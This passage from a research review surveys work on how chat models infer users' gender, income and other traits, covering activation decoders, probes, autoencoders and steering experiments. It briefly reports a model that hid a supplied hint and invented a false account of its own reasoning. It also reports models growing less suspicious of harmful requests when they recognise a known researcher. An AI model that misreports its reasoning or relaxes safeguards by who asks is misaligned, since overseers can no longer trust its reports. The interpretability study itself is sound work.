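For the 8B model, the decoder's output matches the gender the model assumes (73%) more often than the user's true gender (61%). It also predicts the assumed gender better than a linear probe trained on the true genders of PRISM users, even though the decoder, unlike the probe, was not trained on PRISM conversations. If both percentages refer to the same conversations, then in at least 12% of them the decoder names a gender that the model's answers presuppose but that is not the user's.

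A shared default could explain part of the match. If Llama-3.1-8B fills in "male" in most infoboxes and obituaries, whoever the user is, then a decoder that usually answers "male" would agree with the revealed belief most of the time without reading anything specific to the conversation. The SynthSys filter guards against defaults by comparing with p₀, but the PRISM filter only requires that the two requests give the same gender. Readers would need to know how often the most common revealed gender occurs in the filtered conversations to judge the 73% figure.

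### Why asking the model gets worse with size

Choi and colleagues ask the model directly in two ways. In the open version, they ask something like "What gender do you think I am?" and the judge classifies the reply. In the multiple-choice version, they list the options, start the model's answer with "The answer is", and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option's letter.

Asking the 8B model directly often works well, especially with multiple choice. The team tentatively suggests that this model wasn't trained thoroughly enough to refuse. Asking works less well for gender than for other attributes, which fits this explanation, because guessing someone's gender aloud is more sensitive. For the 70B model, accuracy on PRISM drops to 26% with the open question and 6% with multiple choice. The team suggests that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more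 capable.

Refusals could explain the 26%, but not directly the 6%, because the model had to choose a letter and could not refuse. Guessing at random between "male" and "female" would be right about half the time. The most likely reason for a score as low as 6% is that the model nearly always chose "non-binary" as the most noncommittal option. If so, the result reflects what the model learned to say about gender and doesn't show what it assumes when it recommends clothes.

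The decoder's 47% is far better than either way of asking, but no better than a coin toss. Since the team had no usable revealed beliefs for the 70B model, they could compare the decoder only with users' true genders, which the model may often get wrong. The 70B result therefore supports the claim that asking fails, but does not show whether the decoder works.

This seems to conflict with *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, in which single stated probabilities were the most informative in the best models. But that study covered general probability judgments, where evasive answers are less likely. Greater ability should make a model's answers more consistent with each other, but training in discretion should also make them less frank on sensitive subjects. The effect of that training could easily be the larger one when the subject is a user's gender.

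### Teacher, student and 128 numbers

Despite these problems, Holmov and colleagues use direct questions, always as multiple choice and only with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, covers 13 attributes with two to six values each. Five are socio-demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The others describe the user's attitude and state, such as trust in AI, emotional state and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial.

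For each conversation and attribute, they ask the question in at least four layouts that differ in wording and option order. They average the model's answers over the layouts to get a probability for every value, which they call b. On average, fewer than 5% of conversations produced no usable answer for a given attribute. The highest figure was 14.4%, for political orientation in Llama-3.1-8B.

However, the answers were not always stable across layouts. On average across the attributes, 72% to 78% of the layouts produced the most common answer. Coin tosses would average 69% for an attribute with two values and four layouts, because agreement is measured against whichever answer is most common. Agreement was higher for the user's intent, at 92% to 95%. For the less stable attributes, the "belief" depends partly on how the researchers phrased the question.

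The method then uses two frozen copies of the same chat model. The teacher processes the conversation. The student never sees the conversation and receives only a question about the user, such as one about income. Left to itself, it would give the same answer for every conversation. The researchers take the teacher's activations h at the last token of one layer and compress them into a much shorter list, the user vector:

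v = A·h.

A is a table of 128 by 4,096 weights called the read map, so v has 128 numbers instead of 4,096. A write map B turns v back into 4,096 numbers, which the software adds to the student's activations at the same layer:

h′ = h_student + B·v.

The student then answers with probabilities b̂. Training changes only A and B, about 0.01% as many weights as the model has, to make b̂ as close as possible to b. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

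KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b(x) · log [b(x) / b̂(x)],

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that b is 0.1 for low income, 0.7 for middle and 0.2 for high. A student that answers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.18. If training improves its answer to 0.10, 0.65 and 0.25, the divergence falls to 0.007.

The student's only access to the conversation is through the 128 numbers, so they must contain all the information it needs to answer correctly. This pushes the read map to keep what the model's answers about the user depend on and discard the rest.

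### What the user vector preserves

The team trained Belief Self-Distillation on about 50,000 conversations and tested it on another 7,000. Slightly less than half of these conversations are real chats from the WildChat corpus. The rest are adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, which the researchers added because ordinary chats contain few users who seem hostile or malicious. The collection is not a sample of everyday use, although the researchers call it natural conversations.

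They tested reading by training linear probes to predict the model's most probable answer for each attribute from either the full activations or the user vector. The table gives the macro F1, averaged over the attributes.

| Model | Full activations | User vector | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

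The user vector is 32 times shorter than the full activations and loses at most four points. The read map computes it from those activations, so it cannot hold more information than they do. If the goal is only to read the estimate, an ordinary linear probe trained on elicited beliefs does slightly better and is much simpler. The user vector's main advantage is in steering.

The random vectors show how well a probe does without any information about the conversation, which is a much lower baseline than the text floor in *How High Is 0.6?*. Nobody has reported how well word counts predict these elicited beliefs, but they might do quite well, since the model forms its answers from the same words. So even when the labels come from the model, the probe may not be finding anything beyond what the text alone would predict.

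### Stated cues and natural conversations

The probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on stated cues transferred poorly to natural conversations. The researchers built 15,000 artificial messages to train and test the probes, each with a greeting, a cue and a task, such as "Hi! I don't have much money" followed by a request to explain why people must file tax returns. The next table gives the macro F1 of three kinds of probe on these stated cues and on natural conversations.

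| Probe trained on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cues, full activations | 0.99 → 0.43 | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.98 → 0.40 |
| Elicited beliefs, full activations | 0.72 → 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Elicited beliefs, user vector | 0.70 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

A probe trained on stated cues does only slightly better on natural conversations than guessing, which scores about 0.34. A probe trained on natural conversations transfers better. It also recognizes many stated cues, though it does noticeably worse on them in Qwen3-8B.

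The scores of 0.98 and 0.99 are probably inflated. Each value of an attribute has only four fixed phrasings, and the researchers separated training from test data by task, so the same phrasings appear in both. A probe could reach such scores by recognizing a few dozen sentences. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained on more varied statements, and their probes did transfer to names and occupations. The failure to transfer here may therefore be due as much to narrow training sentences as to stated cues in general.

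Another possible explanation is that the probes find the right direction but put the dividing line in the wrong place. The artificial data include every value of every attribute, whereas Llama-3.1-8B assumes a university education in 94% of the natural conversations. The study also reports the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the dividing line. It is the chance that a probe scores a random conversation with a given attribute value higher than a random one without it. Probes trained on stated cues have an AUC of 0.65 or 0.66 on natural conversations, compared with 0.91 or 0.92 for probes trained on elicited beliefs and 0.5 for guessing. The probes trained on stated cues therefore find some of the information, but a badly placed line explains only part of their failure.

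The labels also differ in meaning. A user who writes "I don't really trust AI answers" has stated an attitude, but in other conversations the model may assume distrust because the user double-checks everything. The model could plausibly represent stated and assumed distrust differently. Several of the 13 attributes are attitudes like this, so the transfer scores for demographics alone might be better or worse than the average.

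### The average user

The user vectors for different conversations all point in nearly the same direction. Their cosine similarity with the average vector is 0.89 to 0.92, depending on the model. Squaring that similarity shows that about 80% of a vector's squared length lies along the average, and only the remainder distinguishes one user from another.

When Holmov and colleagues apply their probes to the average vector, the probes predict a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and benign intent in all three models. Only the prediction of benign intent has high confidence (0.98). This is surprising because more than half of the conversations in the collection are adversarial prompts, unless most of those prompts hide their purpose well.

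The average vector over many conversations can differ from the model's guess about an unknown user. If a model assumes a man in 60% of conversations, the average will probably read as male even if the model has no preference when it lacks evidence. The researchers attribute the default to the mix of conversations they used. The average user therefore adds little evidence for the male default that the minimal pairs showed in Llama-3.2-3B.

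### Do different models represent users alike?

The same study finds that the three models arrange their users in similar ways. It uses a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' vectors for the same conversations after subtracting each model's average. In its usual linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where each row of X and Y is one conversation's vector in one of the models, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. For the user vectors it is 0.75 on average, with 0.73 for the least similar pair of models and 0.79 for the most similar. Shuffling the conversations lowers it to 0.01.

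The researchers then took conversations for which two models make different assumptions about the user, and used a single rotation to translate one model's user vectors into the other's space. The second model's probes read the first model's assumption from the translated vectors 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

Both results could arise even if the models' own representations are not very similar. Training shapes every user vector to predict answers to the same 13 questions, so two models that tend to give similar answers should have similar user vectors, whatever the rest of their activations look like. The researchers also fitted the rotation by matching the average vector for each value, such as "low income", in one model with the average for the same value in the other. A stricter test would fit the rotation on some attributes and check it on the rest.

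### Concepts that a person can check

Belief Self-Distillation can read only the attributes that researchers chose in advance. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest open-ended discovery of beliefs as future work. The Transluce decoder accepts any question, but nobody can see which part of the activations produced its answer.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), Huang, Choi and colleagues, from the group that built the first decoder, tried to make the decoder's answers easier to check. Between the chat model and the decoder, they inserted an encoder that reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. The decoder sees only those concepts, and the encoder never sees the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to the question. The team first trained both parts on ordinary web text, using the chat model's activations to predict how a passage continues.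 They then trained only the decoder on SynthSys, holding out gender and age for testing.

With at least 36 million tokens of web text, the new decoder answered the held-out questions about as accurately as one that receives the full activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its advantage is that a person can inspect the active concepts. For one female user, these include a concept for words like "her", "girl" and "she". For one male user, the relevant concepts are the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which support the answer but look more like an association with men's names than an explicit note that the user is a man.

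The same paper illustrates the trouble with asking a model directly. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the answer to a difficult question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut", and later asked it whether it had used any shortcuts. It tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. Decoders that read its activations revealed the hint far more often. This example involves no sensitive personal attribute, so reluctance to guess a user's gender can't be the only reason direct questions fail.

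### Anthropic's descriptions of larger models

Everything so far concerns models with at most 70 billion parameters. The evidence on large commercial systems comes mainly from their developers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) turned the activations of three of Anthropic's own models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, into text without asking any question.

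Their method trains two language models together. The verbalizer receives the activations h at a single token and writes a short description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards both for a small error,

‖h − reconstruction(z)‖².

A description that captures more of the information in h should allow a better reconstruction. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The reconstruction objective does not require the description to be readable or true, so the team first trained the verbalizer to write plausible summaries of text.

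The descriptions mention traits of the user that one can infer from the context, such as gender or occupation. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had settled on Russian as the user's first language. Russian came up in the descriptions before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Four other conversations, with switches to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, followed the same pattern. The team then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

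That finding confirms that the descriptions reflected something real, but it is less certain that this was an assumption about the user. The researchers counted references to the language, which a model would probably also produce if it were only preparing to reply in Russian. The faulty examples could have taught the model to switch languages without assuming anything about who was writing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question. A decoder asked whether the model takes the user for a Russian can guess a plausible answer, but a verbalizer that gets no question has no such cue. When they trained verbalizers to answer questions, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. But unprompted descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and training did not make those claims rarer. Claims are more trustworthy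 when they describe general themes rather than details, or when they recur at several tokens. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows how often the descriptions are wrong about what a model assumes.

Anthropic's interest in such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that methods that inspect activations directly have become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Behavioral evidence also indicates that the largest models adapt to who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher. However, this finding concerns recognition of a named person, so it is weak evidence of how such models represent an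 ordinary user's age or income.

### Reading an assumption or making a new one

In all the methods that answer in words, the decoder is a full language model with its own knowledge of people. It might recover parts of the conversation from the activations, such as a mention of two children and a husband, and infer the user's gender itself. Linear probes have this weakness to a much smaller degree. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the problem text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to reading activations in natural language. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether such descriptions reveal how a model works inside or only what it received as input.

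Leaving the system prompt out of the recording only partly prevents the decoder from drawing its own conclusions, because the activations at the user's message may still contain traces of a phrase like "mother of two". The better match with revealed beliefs doesn't prove that the decoder is reading the chat model's assumptions either. The Transluce decoder starts as a copy of the chat model, so if both assume that people who write about engineering are men, the decoder's own guess will repeat the chat model's mistakes. A useful test would be to give another copy of the chat model the plain text of the PRISM conversations, train it on the same questions, and see whether it predicts the revealed gender as well as the decoder's 73%.

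Decoders can also miss information that the activations contain. Anthropic trains decoders of this kind, which it calls activation oracles, and describes earlier successes, including reports of a model's beliefs about its user, as limited to narrow settings. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. A chat model may therefore have made an assumption about the user's religion even if a decoder reports none.

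Changing the activations while keeping the text the same can separate the two explanations more directly. The decoder's answer should change along with the chat model's behavior if the decoder reads the chat model's assumption, and stay the same if it only reconstructs the conversation.

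## How answers change when the estimate is steered

Researchers test whether a chat model uses its estimate of the user by changing the estimate while keeping the user's words the same. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes such an experiment on LLaMa2Chat-13B, and several later studies adapt its method.

### The Harvard experiment

For each user attribute, the Harvard team wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" for gender. The chatbot answered each question twice, once while the software pushed its activations toward one group of users and once while it pushed them toward a contrasting group. The contrasts were older adults versus adolescents, women versus men, college versus some schooling, and high versus low socioeconomic status.

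The push uses the control probes, which the team had trained at the end of the user's own message. At each layer from 20 to 29, the software replaces the activations h at the last token with

h' = h + 8v,

where v is the direction of that layer's probe weights. It does this again for every new token until the answer is complete. All ten layers write to the same residual stream, so their pushes accumulate. The team picked the layers and the strength of 8 by trying them on a few questions outside the test. The model always chose the most probable next token, so the two answers to a question can't differ through random word choice.

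GPT-4 then compares the two answers. Its instructions name one of the two groups, such as female users, and it must pick the answer more targeted to that group. The software chooses at random which group to name and which answer comes first. The steering counts as successful if GPT-4 picks the answer steered toward the named group, so guessing would succeed on about 15 of the 30 questions.

| Attribute | Control probes | Reading probes |
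|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 (30 of 30) | 0.90 (27 of 30) |
| Gender | 0.93 (28 of 30) | 0.80 (24 of 30) |
| Education | 1.00 (30 of 30) | 0.87 (26 of 30) |
| SES | 0.97 (29 of 30) | 0.93 (28 of 30) |

Guessing would produce even the lowest score, 24 out of 30, only about once in 1,400 attempts, so GPT-4 can clearly match the answers to their groups.

### Why the better readers steer worse

The reading probes identify the simulated users slightly more accurately than the control probes but steer less well, failing on 15 of the 120 questions compared with 3 for the control probes. The gap is at most four questions for any single attribute, so the total is stronger evidence than the result for any one attribute.

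The team hypothesizes that the difference comes from what the model was doing when they recorded its activations. The reading probes learned from activations recorded when the model only had to name an attribute such as age. The control probes learned from activations recorded when it was about to help with a recipe or an essay, which is much closer to what it is doing when it is steered.

An appendix adds a geometric explanation. In a two-dimensional picture of layer 26, moving other users' activations along the reading probe's direction for "older adult" takes them outside the region where real activations lie, while moving them along the control probe's direction keeps them inside it. The later layers were trained only on ordinary activations, so they might respond poorly to the displaced ones. The picture covers only one class at one layer, but the two explanations are consistent.

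The researchers moved the activations the same distance with both kinds of probe, so a larger shift does not explain the result. But the comparison was not entirely even. If the reading direction takes activations out of their normal region sooner, a smaller shift might have worked better for it, and the paper gives success rates at only one distance.

The control probe for gender is better than the reading probe at changing the model's answers, but worse at identifying the user's gender from unfamiliar text. When the team applied both probes to comments by 3,044 Reddit users, the reading probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and women) of 0.85, and the control probe reached only 0.70.

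### What changed in the answers

The experiment includes the Hawaii question from the introduction, and the model again denies that direct flights exist when the researchers set the user's status to low. The user lives in Los Angeles in the paper's list of questions, but in Boston in the lecture. The denial would be even more clearly false for Los Angeles, which has many nonstop flights to Hawaii.

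Steering the chatbot's estimate of the user's education changes how simply it explains a topic. When the user asks about the central dogma of molecular biology, the chatbot steered toward "college and more" explains that genetic information flows from DNA to RNA to proteins. Steered toward "some schooling", it describes DNA as "a special book" and RNA as a little delivery boy who carries a message from the big kid to the little kid. The simpler version also gets the biology wrong, since it describes a protein as a new copy of the cell. Steering toward "some schooling" also simplifies an explanation of supply and demand, with toys as the goods and kids as the buyers.

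These answers seem to be written for a young child. The training data defined "some schooling" as anything before high school, and most people at that stage are children. An adult who left school at 14 would probably not want an answer about toys, so the steering vector for education also seems to capture age to a large extent. The team acknowledges that it assumed the model represents the attributes independently.

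In another example, the user asks for the three best car brands. The chatbot says in both answers that "best" is subjective. With the status set to high, it opens with "Good day to you, sir/madam!" and lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi. With the status set to low, it advises the user to think about budget, reliability and fuel economy, and never names a brand. The user marked as low status gets less help with the same request, which is more troubling than a difference in taste.

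Other changes could be useful. When the chatbot is steered toward "older adult" and asked about healthy meals, it first asks about allergies and dietary restrictions, then mentions heart disease, diabetes and bone health. A doctor might do much the same with an older patient.

As the team gradually strengthened the push toward high status, the chatbot also recommended increasingly expensive cars and New York apartments. This is good evidence that the vector affects the prices of the suggestions, because a chance difference between two answers would not normally grow with the strength of the push.

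### What a success rate of 1.00 leaves out

GPT-4's choice shows only that two answers differ in the expected direction, not how large the difference is or how much harm it does. Suggesting bird watching to an older user and denying that direct flights exist each count as one success.

GPT-4 may also rely on style. In both published examples for age, the answer for adolescents begins with "Hey there!" and contains emojis, and the answer for older adults does neither. The two lists of healthy meals overlap heavily, with fruit, vegetables, lean protein and whole grains in both. GPT-4 could score 30 out of 30 on age from the greetings alone, even if the advice were the same.

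GPT-4 compares two answers steered in opposite directions, with no unsteered answer as a baseline. If steering toward "adolescent" changed the text a lot and steering toward "older adult" did nothing, the test would still succeed. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how far steering in either direction moves the chatbot from its normal behavior.

The 120 questions are also ones where steering is most likely to have an effect. Some already hint at who the user is, including a request for tips on staying independent "as I age" and one about shaving facial hair. Many others ask for personal recommendations, which ought to depend on the user's identity. The 97% success rate on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how steering would affect a request to fix a spreadsheet.

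*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* reports no random-vector control. This matters less here than in most steering experiments, because even if random steering made two answers different, GPT-4 would have no consistent way to match them to women and men, and should score about 50%. The lack of a comparison with a direction for something related matters more. Steering one answer toward cheerful informality and the other toward formality might pass many of the age questions, although neither direction has anything to do with age.

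### Restoring the identity that a user has stated

Neplenbroek and colleagues use the Harvard method to correct a model when stereotyped topics have shifted its estimate away from the group the user stated and toward another. They steer the activations back toward the stated group, using the weights of their own probes.

The stated group was then the most likely one, measured by surprisal, at the end of more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups the figure was 100%. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers, both when the user asked about it directly and when they asked for something like book recommendations. This worked even for OLMo 2 7B, which otherwise tended to lose the information.

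The surprisal result partly reflects how the probes were trained. They were trained at the end of "I think the gender of this user is", where the next word would be "female" or "male", so a vector fitted there may simply make that word more likely. The results at high steering strengths also suggest this. As the researchers increased the strength, the answers mentioned the user's group more and more, until they consisted only of the group's name.

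Steering toward "no information" mostly failed. It was meant to stop a model from guessing a user's group when the user had not revealed it but had talked about, for example, stereotypically Asian food. For some attributes, steering made the stereotyped group less likely, as measured by surprisal. But in response to indirect prompts, such as a request for a story about the user, the models generally mentioned that group more often than they did without steering.

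One possible reason is that the probe learned the "no information" class from greetings that lacked a demographic statement. Adding that class's vector makes the activations more like those of such a greeting, but it doesn't remove whatever six rounds of conversation about miso soup have contributed to the guess. Ablation might remove it more effectively.

### Steering through the decoder

Choi and colleagues steer with the decoder that answers questions about Llama-3.1-8B's activations, instead of a fixed vector. They look for a change in the activations that changes the decoder's answers. To change the model's estimate of a user from Swiss to Lebanese, for example, they write ten questions about the user and treat the answers that point to Lebanon as correct. They then adjust the activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to give those answers. Finally, they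 put the altered activations back into the chat model and have it write a Wikipedia infobox about the user.

The users in this test describe themselves in stereotyped terms without naming the attribute. For gender, the researchers measure the probability that the model fills in the target value. For country, occupation and religion, they let the model write freely and have GPT-4.1-mini judge the result.

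The method works for most pairs of values when the decoder reads every layer. The decoder switches to the new answer almost immediately, while the chat model's answers change more gradually over the 20 steps. The two match fairly closely for gender but less well for the other attributes.

Steering works poorly when the decoder reads only a middle layer. The decoder's estimate of the user's country or gender still changes, but the chat model's text changes much less. The 20 steering steps apparently change the estimate without affecting whatever the chat model relies on. The same happens with a decoder that reads the keys and values of the attention layers (the numbers those layers use to look up earlier tokens).

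All three decoders read user attributes about equally well on unaltered activations, so their accuracy didn't predict this. Training data had a similar effect. A decoder trained on general questions about activations read the self-descriptions almost perfectly, yet it steered worse than the one trained on questions about users. Together with the results from the Harvard probes, this is fairly strong evidence that researchers can't infer control from reading accuracy and have to test control separately.

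### Editing a few neurons

The same team also steered the chat model without using the decoder. They traced the model's computations to find neurons (single units inside its layers) that strongly affect which country it assigns to a user. From these, they selected 14 neurons by hand for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Then, only at the tokens of the user's message, they set these neurons to between 10% and 90% of an extreme value from their usual range.

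One user in the test can't start the day without kimchi stew. As the researchers turn up the France neurons, the chat model becomes more likely to write "France" in this user's infobox. This is expected, since they chose the neurons for their influence on that output. More informatively, the decoder's reading also rises, tracking the chat model reasonably closely, although the decoder was never trained on edits of this kind. The decoder that reads only the middle layer does this as well as the one that reads every layer.

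The change to "France" is some evidence that the decoder does more than reconstruct the conversation, because a decoder that recovered only the user's words about kimchi should still answer "South Korea". But the France neurons might add France to the activations as a topic, without connecting it to the user, and a decoder that picked up this topic would also answer "France".

### Changing the model's answers about its user

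Holmov and colleagues provide the most thorough comparison with random vectors. For each pair of values, such as male and female, they subtract the average user vector (the compressed list of 128 numbers) for conversations with one value from the average for the other. Their trained write map turns this difference into a vector that they add to the activations at one layer. They compare this with ordinary steering, which uses the difference between the average full activations, and with adding a random vector of the same length.

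The outcome is the flip rate, the share of multiple-choice answers about the user that change when the estimate is steered. Each model has 4,300 trials, with 50 conversations for each of 86 pairs of values.

| Model | User vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Ordinary steering had a flip rate of 38% in Qwen3-8B, but pushing in an arbitrary direction produced more than two thirds of that rate. In OLMo-3-7B, ordinary steering beat the best of three random pushes in 8 of 20 comparisons. Luck alone would give 5, and the difference is too small to rule out chance. The user vector won at least 15 of the 20 comparisons in every model.

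These pushes are also large, with tested strengths of up to about twice the average length of the activations in Llama and OLMo. For each method, the researchers report the strength that flipped the most answers among those at which no more than 15% of the questions stopped producing a usable answer.

The low figures for ordinary steering are compatible with the Harvard results. The Harvard team steered at ten layers instead of one, used probe weights instead of averages, and asked which of two texts suited a group better. A model's multiple-choice answer can also stay the same while its probabilities shift considerably.

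The user vector has an advantage on this test because it was trained to make a copy of the model answer these same kinds of questions. The write map therefore learned where changing the activations changes such answers. When the researchers kept the user vector and replaced the learned map with a random one, steering got worse for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen.

The control is also imprecise. An intervention on one attribute flipped an average of 37% of Llama's answers about the other 12, compared with 78% for the intended attribute. Even that 37% is higher than the rate ordinary steering achieved on the attribute it targeted. Some of the spillover may be reasonable, since a model that assumes its user has a high income could also raise the odds that they went to university. But it also means that a change in the answers after steering "gender" might come from a change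 in the assumed income or mood.

### What the model says and what it advises

Steering could change how the model describes the user without changing its advice, which is what users mostly come for. It might make the model more likely to choose "low income" on a multiple-choice question about the user's income but leave its hotel recommendations the same. It might also do the reverse, leading the model to recommend cheaper hotels while still describing the user as middle class if asked.

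| Source | Statements about the user | Advice and other answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* | None reported | GPT-4 matched 117 of 120 pairs of answers to the right groups |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Stated group most likely in over 77% of conversations | Stated group mentioned more often |
| Choi and colleagues | Infobox entries changed for most pairs of values | None reported |
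| Holmov and colleagues | 44% to 78% of answers flipped | A few examples |

The examples from Holmov and colleagues include changes to a story's main character and to a film recommendation. They show that the user vector can affect more than multiple-choice answers, but not how often it does. The Harvard experiment used 120 pairs of answers but included no check on whether the model would describe its user differently. It would be straightforward to measure both the answers and the model's description of its user in the same steered model, with random vectors for comparison, and this would show whether the two change together.

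A small demonstration from August 2026 links the probe's reading to the model's advice in a single conversation. Adding an emoji to the earlier question about staying calm during turbulence flips the gender reading in Llama-3.2-3B from male to female. With the emoji, the model also discusses anxiety more openly and offers more reassurance. When the author keeps the emoji but steers the activations back toward male, the probe reads male at 0.998 and the answer no longer emphasizes anxiety.

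This design is appealing because it undoes a cue's effect without removing the cue. If the emoji had affected the answer only as a word in the text, steering the gender estimate should have made no difference. However, the steering moves the reading back about twice as far, in logits, as the emoji had shifted it, so the reading ends up far more male than it was originally. The demonstration also doesn't include a random push for comparison, and a strong enough push in many directions might make an answer less emotional. Its author warns against generalizing from one example.

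The effects extend beyond tone and recommendations. Holmov and colleagues find that what a model infers about the user's intent also affects whether it refuses a request.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even if steering along a vector changes the answers as intended, the vector is not necessarily the model's representation of the attribute, because other vectors may work just as well. Suppose that the activations consist of two numbers and that the later layers use only their sum. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (0, 1), which is at right angles to it, or (3, −2), so no experiment on the outputs could show which of them is the real direction.

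Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general form. For a small push, the scores o that the model gives to possible next tokens change approximately in proportion to the push:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

The Jacobian, J, is a table that lists how strongly each score responds to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, adding v₀ to the activations doesn't change the outputs. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. In the example, v₀ is (1, −1), because adding it leaves the sum unchanged.

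They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits of the output, including formality and politeness. When they added random vectors at right angles to a steering vector, the scores that separate classifiers gave the resulting texts barely changed. The average difference was about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the common threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also constructed steering vectors for each trait by two methods. The two vectors often had little in common, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the texts they produced scored about the same.

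The experimental evidence is weaker than the argument. Two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions may produce similar texts because both have very little effect. Adding the extra vector also changed the model's next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering itself had, even though five trait scores hardly changed.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also base their estimate of how many directions don't affect the outputs on activations from only 200 prompts, which can't vary along more than 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions however the model works. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the directions in which activations don't vary are the ones that don't affect the outputs. The equation itself describes small pushes on a given prompt, while user-model studies apply large ones to many different prompts.

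None of the five traits is an attribute of the user. But the Harvard experiment did find two vectors for the same user attribute, since the reading and control probes both steer age, gender, education and socioeconomic status well above chance. Steering is no less effective when more than one vector works. But success shows only that a vector can change the model's behavior, so researchers need other evidence before they call it the model's estimate of the user.

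### An estimate of the user or a change of subject

A steering vector can also work for the wrong reason. The vector for "upper class" comes from conversations with simulated wealthy users, who presumably mention yachts, private schools and expensive brands. Adding it could make the model treat its user as wealthy and tailor its suggestions to match. Or it could simply make luxury-related words like "Mercedes-Benz" more likely, whoever is asking. In either case, the model would suggest expensive cars, and their prices would rise with stronger steering.

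The "dress" problem can occur in the activations as well as in the prompt. If the steering vector also encodes a topic, steering changes part of the content as well as the inferred background, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the user estimate.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* compares activations from conversations with and without demographic cues, and checks its edits against a random direction. It attributes the internal signal only to the cues, not specifically to their demographic content, because a cue such as a hobby also introduces its own topic. The random direction can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the model's belief about the user's demographics, since it carries neither.

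Some of the Harvard answers are hard to explain by topic alone. The greeting "Good day to you, sir/madam!" has little to do with cars. The team found that steering with the control probes changed such greetings consistently, while steering with the reading probes could introduce luxury brands and leave the original greeting unchanged. Perhaps the control vectors affect how the model treats its user, while the reading vectors have more effect on the subject of the answer. But formal greetings and luxury brands also occur together in advertising, so a vector for that style of writing could produce both.

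Questions about other people would be a better test. Suppose a user asks for a birthday present for a brother who is a student on a tight budget, and researchers steer the user's status to high. A model that now represents the user as rich might suggest a more generous gift, but it should still describe the brother as short of money and choose something useful to a student. If steering only made luxury more prominent in the model's answers, the model would be more likely to fail to account for the brother's circumstances. The prediction is more precise for gender. Steering the user from male to female should change advice on what the user should wear to a wedding, but not advice on what the user's father should wear. The Harvard list has no such questions, although adding 30 would require no new probes.

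## Whether the estimate shapes answers in ordinary conversations

Steering can push a model's activations much further than any conversation would, so its success doesn't show how much the user estimate matters in an unsteered conversation where the user simply mentions a holiday or a hobby. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, published by Indiana University researchers in August 2026, measured both the activations and the answers in such conversations. It used five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4.

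### Matched conversations about films

The team had GPT-4o write 50 scenarios, each as a set of five-turn conversations between a user and an assistant. In the cued version, every user turn contains one cue for a demographic group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. The neutral version replaces the cues with filler unrelated to any group. The assistant's turns cover the same topics in both versions, and neither version names the group. Both end with the same request for five films, which the model answers without any random word choice.

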